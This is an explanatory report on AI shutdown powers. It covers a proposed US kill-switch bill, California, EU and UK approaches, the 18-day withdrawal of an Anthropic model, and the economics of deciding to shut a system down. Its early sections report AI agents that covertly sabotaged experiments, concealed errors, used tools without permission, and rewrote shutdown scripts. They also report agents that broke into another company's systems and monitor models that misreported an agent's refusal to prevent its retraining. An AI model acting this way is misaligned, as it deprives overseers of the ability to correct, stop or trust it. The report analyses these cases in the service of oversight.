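People can only count the incidents they find, and the Australian government did not learn of the Medicare break-in for months. Tech Times UK's *AI Model Claims It Doesn't Answer to Humans and Must Be 'Freed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six other incidents in September, in which internal models had reportedly concealed errors, made up information and used tools without permission. An agent that hides its errors can keep running longer, whether or not it would resist an order to stop.

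Lynch and colleagues tested whether AI agents in a simulated AI laboratory would secretly interfere with an experiment they had to run but objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 made one unauthorised change without telling anyone. Ten other models did nothing covert in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes blocked or changed the work openly. Open interference is still disobedience, but it gives staff the chance to overrule the agent or switch it off.

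Developers increasingly use AI models to monitor other AI models, but the monitors can fail too. In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues had a model supervise a simulated agent that refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and then report whether the agent had complied. They told the supervising model that developers would use a report of non-compliance to train the agent to stop refusing. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong answer in all ten runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven, while GPT-5.4 never did. When the researchers reversed the consequences, the three models made no errors in 30 runs. The samples are small, but they suggest that a monitor may misreport an agent's refusal when it agrees with it, so adding a second monitor of the same kind might not help much.

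### Why the damage has been limited so far

In its October review, METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models as of July 2026 mainly to their limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or training. METR was also not confident that the methods behind Anthropic's report would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that models are not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to pose catastrophic risks, and that the company's audits can't rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

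Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro often rewrote its shutdown script but had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. So an operator whose script failed could still have stopped it by other means. A more capable model with the same tendency would leave the operator fewer ways to stop it.

That reassurance may not last. Anthropic has also said that its experiments suggest small AI models may be months away from being able to copy themselves onto internet-connected household devices, such as Android TVs and smart ovens. These models would be far weaker than the ones in data centres, but their operators could not stop them by shutting down a data centre, and most owners of an infected device would not know they needed to unplug it.

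## Who may order a shutdown, and would they act in time?

Staff can usually stop a model that runs on their own company's servers, but they may not want to, and US law gives no official clear authority to make them. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create that authority.

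### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply to companies that run an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product built on one. A company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' earnings. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update these definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

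Each company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

DHS could order a company to act once one of these incidents has occurred:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
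- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, or during "other structured testing".

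The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which DHS would then verify. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

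A company that neglected its general duties could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The larger fine is about 15 times the daily sales of a company that earns $500 million a year from its model. But a company that earned $50 billion a year would take in $137 million a day, so it could disobey for a while and still make money. DHS could ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court, which would probably worry it more than the fine.

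*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. Waiting for ten deaths would often be too late. But a system may hide an action from a monitor long before any harm occurs, and OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's monitoring by October. The bill could therefore allow very early action in some cases and none in others that are just as dangerous.

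The reporting deadline is a bigger problem. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it to DHS, far longer than it takes to transfer a copy of the model's weights off-site. California's SB 53 allows only 24 hours in the most urgent cases.

### A test escape, an internal model and an open-weight model

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the Hugging Face breach. But *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) notes that the breach began during a security test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill's exclusion for testing applied. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents got out. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". DHS could issue the order before the dispute was settled, since an appeal wouldn't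 suspend it, but its lawyers might hesitate. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

The bill may also not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. A company like OpenAI would meet the three conditions through its public products, and the bill's duties would then arguably extend to its unreleased models, provided they cost enough to develop. But the bill would not apply to a laboratory that had built a powerful model and sold nothing, even if it were using the model to automate AI research, the use that most worried the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*.

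The bill would do much less about open-weight models. Few of their developers are likely to earn $500 million a year from them, and an order to a developer wouldn't reach downloaded copies. A large cloud company that earned enough from hosting such a model might qualify as the operator, so DHS could order it to stop, but that order wouldn't affect people running the model on their own machines. Lieu seems to accept this limit. In August he argued in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill should pass that year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking companies.

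### Other laws and proposals

Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that the bill was still in committee on 15 September. If it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Feldgoise and colleagues list two bills in Congress, S. 5417 in the Senate and one from the Republican Tom Kean in the House, among recent proposals to require kill switches. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by the Republican Josh Hawley, would instead have the Energy Department set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Evaluation could identify a dangerous model before anyone needed to shut it down, but it wouldn't help with dangers the evaluators missed.

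California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement two years before Lieu's bill. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training a model that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. This meant halting the training and every copy or altered version of the model, but only those the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in advance, which H.R. 9917 doesn't require.

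Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. On 18 September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving very large models, he issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. A governor's order mainly directs state agencies, so California would probably need a new law to impose a general shutdown duty on developers.

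Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead gives the off switch to the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps to run a power network. They must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This suits a hospital or factory whose staff can see the system going wrong. It would do little about an agent that had broken into somebody else's computers, because the people who saw the damage would not have the button. The European Commission's power to order a general-purpose model off the market suits that case better, though it wasn't designed for emergencies that last minutes.

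### Why the UK refused

In the summer of 2026, members of both houses of the British Parliament proposed a legal power to switch off an AI model in an emergency. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, called it a "last-resort power". The Cabinet Office rejected the proposal on 11 September, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who was thinking of superintelligent systems built in the United States, agreed that such a switch "will do little to protect you", as quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

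Although this is a good argument against relying on a British switch to stop a foreign attack, it is a weak argument against having one. If an AI service began corrupting records in British hospitals, cutting off British access would protect those hospitals even if the model kept running in Virginia. The government could also shut down a copy running in a British data centre.

*Guardrails for growth*, published by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British AI policy. It points out that the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, depends on voluntary cooperation and can't ensure action when it disagrees with a company about safety.

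On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that would include people's ability to tell when AI is going wrong and "step in". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI and more money for testing and cyber defence, but no shutdown power. It is hard to see how officials could step in against an unwilling company without that power.

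### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government had already forced a company to withdraw a frontier model, using a law written for another purpose. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order under export control law barring all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off every customer that evening.

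The order came from the Commerce Department, reportedly after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, this raised concern in the White House about China's access to the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. It said that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that hardly any developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone.

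Outsiders can't tell whether the government overreacted, because it didn't publish its evidence and Anthropic had an interest in playing the danger down. Late in June the administration let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after they began, and access returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments.

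Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the withdrawn model, but the disruption seems to have been modest, largely because the company's older models kept working. The note-taking service Notion, for example, switched its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, and IsDown's *Outage in Notion* (2026) classed the incident as minor. Fable 5 was also very new, so few organisations could have built much around it.

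The case shows that a cooperative developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours of an order. It doesn't show whether a rogue system could be stopped, because neither model was resisting or had escaped. The order also concerned who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to stop running them.

Lieu's office complained that Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly," and it presented the bill as a remedy. But a jailbreak that has not yet caused serious damage doesn't clearly fit any of the bill's four kinds of incident, so a future administration with the same worry might well use export controls again.

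### How likely must the harm be?

Suppose shutting down a system costs *C* and would prevent a harm of size *H* that officials think will otherwise happen with probability *p*. The shutdown prevents an average loss of *pH*, so it is justified when *pH* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If the shutdown costs $2 billion and the harm would be $50 billion, officials should act when the probability is above 4%.

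The threshold changes with what a shutdown can achieve and who pays for it. These figures are invented, but they show how much it can move:

| Situation | Cost of stopping | Harm prevented | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $2 billion | $50 billion | 4% |
| Copies elsewhere would still do half the harm | $2 billion | $25 billion | 8% |
| A national block prevents a tenth of the harm | $2 billion | $5 billion | 40% |
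| Hospitals and banks depend on the system | $20 billion | $50 billion | 40% |
| A company counts only its own losses | $1.5 billion | $10 billion | 15% |

The third row is roughly the British government's argument. It makes a shutdown power less useful, but using that power would still be right in some emergencies.

Officials can also take measures short of a full shutdown. Suppose they could disable the model's internet access for $200 million, and this would prevent $40 billion of the $50 billion harm. That is worth doing if the probability of the harm is above 0.5%. Moving to a full shutdown would then cost another $1.8 billion and prevent the last $10 billion, so it is worth doing only if the probability is above 18%. Officials who have the milder option should use it much sooner than they would use a full shutdown if that were their only choice, and should wait much longer before shutting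 the model down fully. The measures DHS would consider under H.R. 9917 are therefore among the most useful parts of the bill.

### Why people might wait anyway

If the probability of disaster is 4% when an alarm sounds, 24 out of 25 alarms are false on average. An official who followed the rule could shut down a major service repeatedly, at $2 billion each time, before preventing a disaster. Few politicians would stay in office after several such false alarms. Even a shutdown that did prevent a disaster might earn the official no credit, because nobody could show that the disaster would have happened.

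The rule also requires a probability, and nobody can measure the chance of something that has never occurred. Two honest experts might estimate it at 1% and 10%, and those estimates would lead to opposite decisions. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information.

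A short pause is often better than waiting for more information, though waiting can be sensible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an alarm is real, investigators can find out within a day, and a one-day pause costs $200 million. The pause is worth it if a real emergency would do more than $2 billion of damage that day. This reasoning holds only if officials can lift a shutdown as easily as they impose it.

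Companies have further reasons to delay. They lose sales and perhaps customers as soon as they switch a system off, while much of the harm they prevent would have fallen on other people. Michael Vermeer of RAND, whose study of drastic responses is mentioned above, said that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial. A company may also fear admitting to an incident. Under H.R. 9917, reporting one would give DHS grounds for an order, so the company might take a long time to decide that an incident had happened.

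### Dependence on AI

Every organisation that relies on a model adds to the harm that switching it off would cause. After the Fable order, CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quoted a warning about the consequences for European and British hospitals, energy providers and banks. Lieu's bill prompted similar worries in the technology press about business continuity. If a hospital can't schedule operations without a model, an official deciding whether to shut the model down may have to weigh certain harm to patients now against a possible disaster later.

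Dependence can also raise *H*, because a faulty model can do more damage if it helps to run hospitals. The threshold rises only if the losses from a shutdown grow faster than the harm. But officials can easily see those losses and have to guess the harm, so dependence is likely to make them more reluctant to order a shutdown.

A backup system reduces the harm a shutdown causes without making a disaster worse. Notion had one ready because Anthropic offered an older model. An older model from the same developer wouldn't help if a fault affected all of that developer's models or an order closed its whole service, so a hospital would be safer with a second supplier or staff who could do the work by hand. British organisations need such arrangements even though their own government has refused a kill switch, because an American order can cut them off without anyone in Britain being consulted.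 Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, makes the related argument that British firms should rely less on foreign technology.

### False alarms and political abuse

A government that can close an AI service in an emergency can also claim an emergency to punish a company, favour its rivals or silence a service people use to criticise the government. The Fable order shows why this worry is reasonable, whatever its real motive. It came during the government's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, in which one court later found unconstitutional retaliation. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that proposals for kill switches don't make clear who may use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

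H.R. 9917 clearly answers the first of these objections and includes some protection against abuse. The Secretary must consult two other officials, keep the response proportionate and report to Congress, and an appeals court can review the order. But the Secretary doesn't need the other officials' agreement, decides any request to reconsider the order, and can reject such a request by ignoring it. The bill sets no deadline for the report to Congress or for an order to expire. Its definition of an incident involving concealment is also so broad that DHS could probably find grounds to act against most leading developers, given how often their models have concealed errors.

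Requiring a judge's approval before every shutdown would prevent some abuse but might take too long. A better rule would let officials order a short shutdown at once, which would lapse after perhaps three days unless a court extended it. To get an extension, the government would have to show the court its evidence while the company could still recover most of its business. The government could still issue one bad order after another, so a court should also be able to forbid repeat orders that aren't based on new evidence.

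### Agreeing the rules beforehand

Most of these delays come from arguments that people could have had earlier. A developer and a regulator can agree, before anything goes wrong, that certain events will lead to a pause without further debate. An unexplained copy of the weights on an outside server would be a good trigger, because staff can check for one without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. The agreement should also specify what to shut down. Feldgoise and colleagues note that blocking accounts or internet addresses may be enough against a criminal using a commercial model, while stopping an agent that has secretly escaped may require several broader measures at once.

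Someone must have the authority to order a shutdown at any hour, and a deputy must have it if that person doesn't answer. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies have "no prayer" of making a kill switch work. Nitzberg suggested an extreme form of the licensed chip, which would need a new message from the authorities every minute to keep running. The system would then stop if officials failed to decide.

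A company could write most of these rules for itself, but competition would give it a reason to loosen strict triggers or interpret them leniently. If every developer had the same triggers, and outside evaluators checked whether each had obeyed them, a company would lose less by being careful. Common rules can make a developer's own off switch more dependable, even if no official ever orders a shutdown.

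The rules also need to specify what evidence will allow a system to be restarted. Staff will then be more willing to switch it off, and a government will find it harder to prolong a shutdown for political reasons. In June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department had to settle those terms while customers waited.
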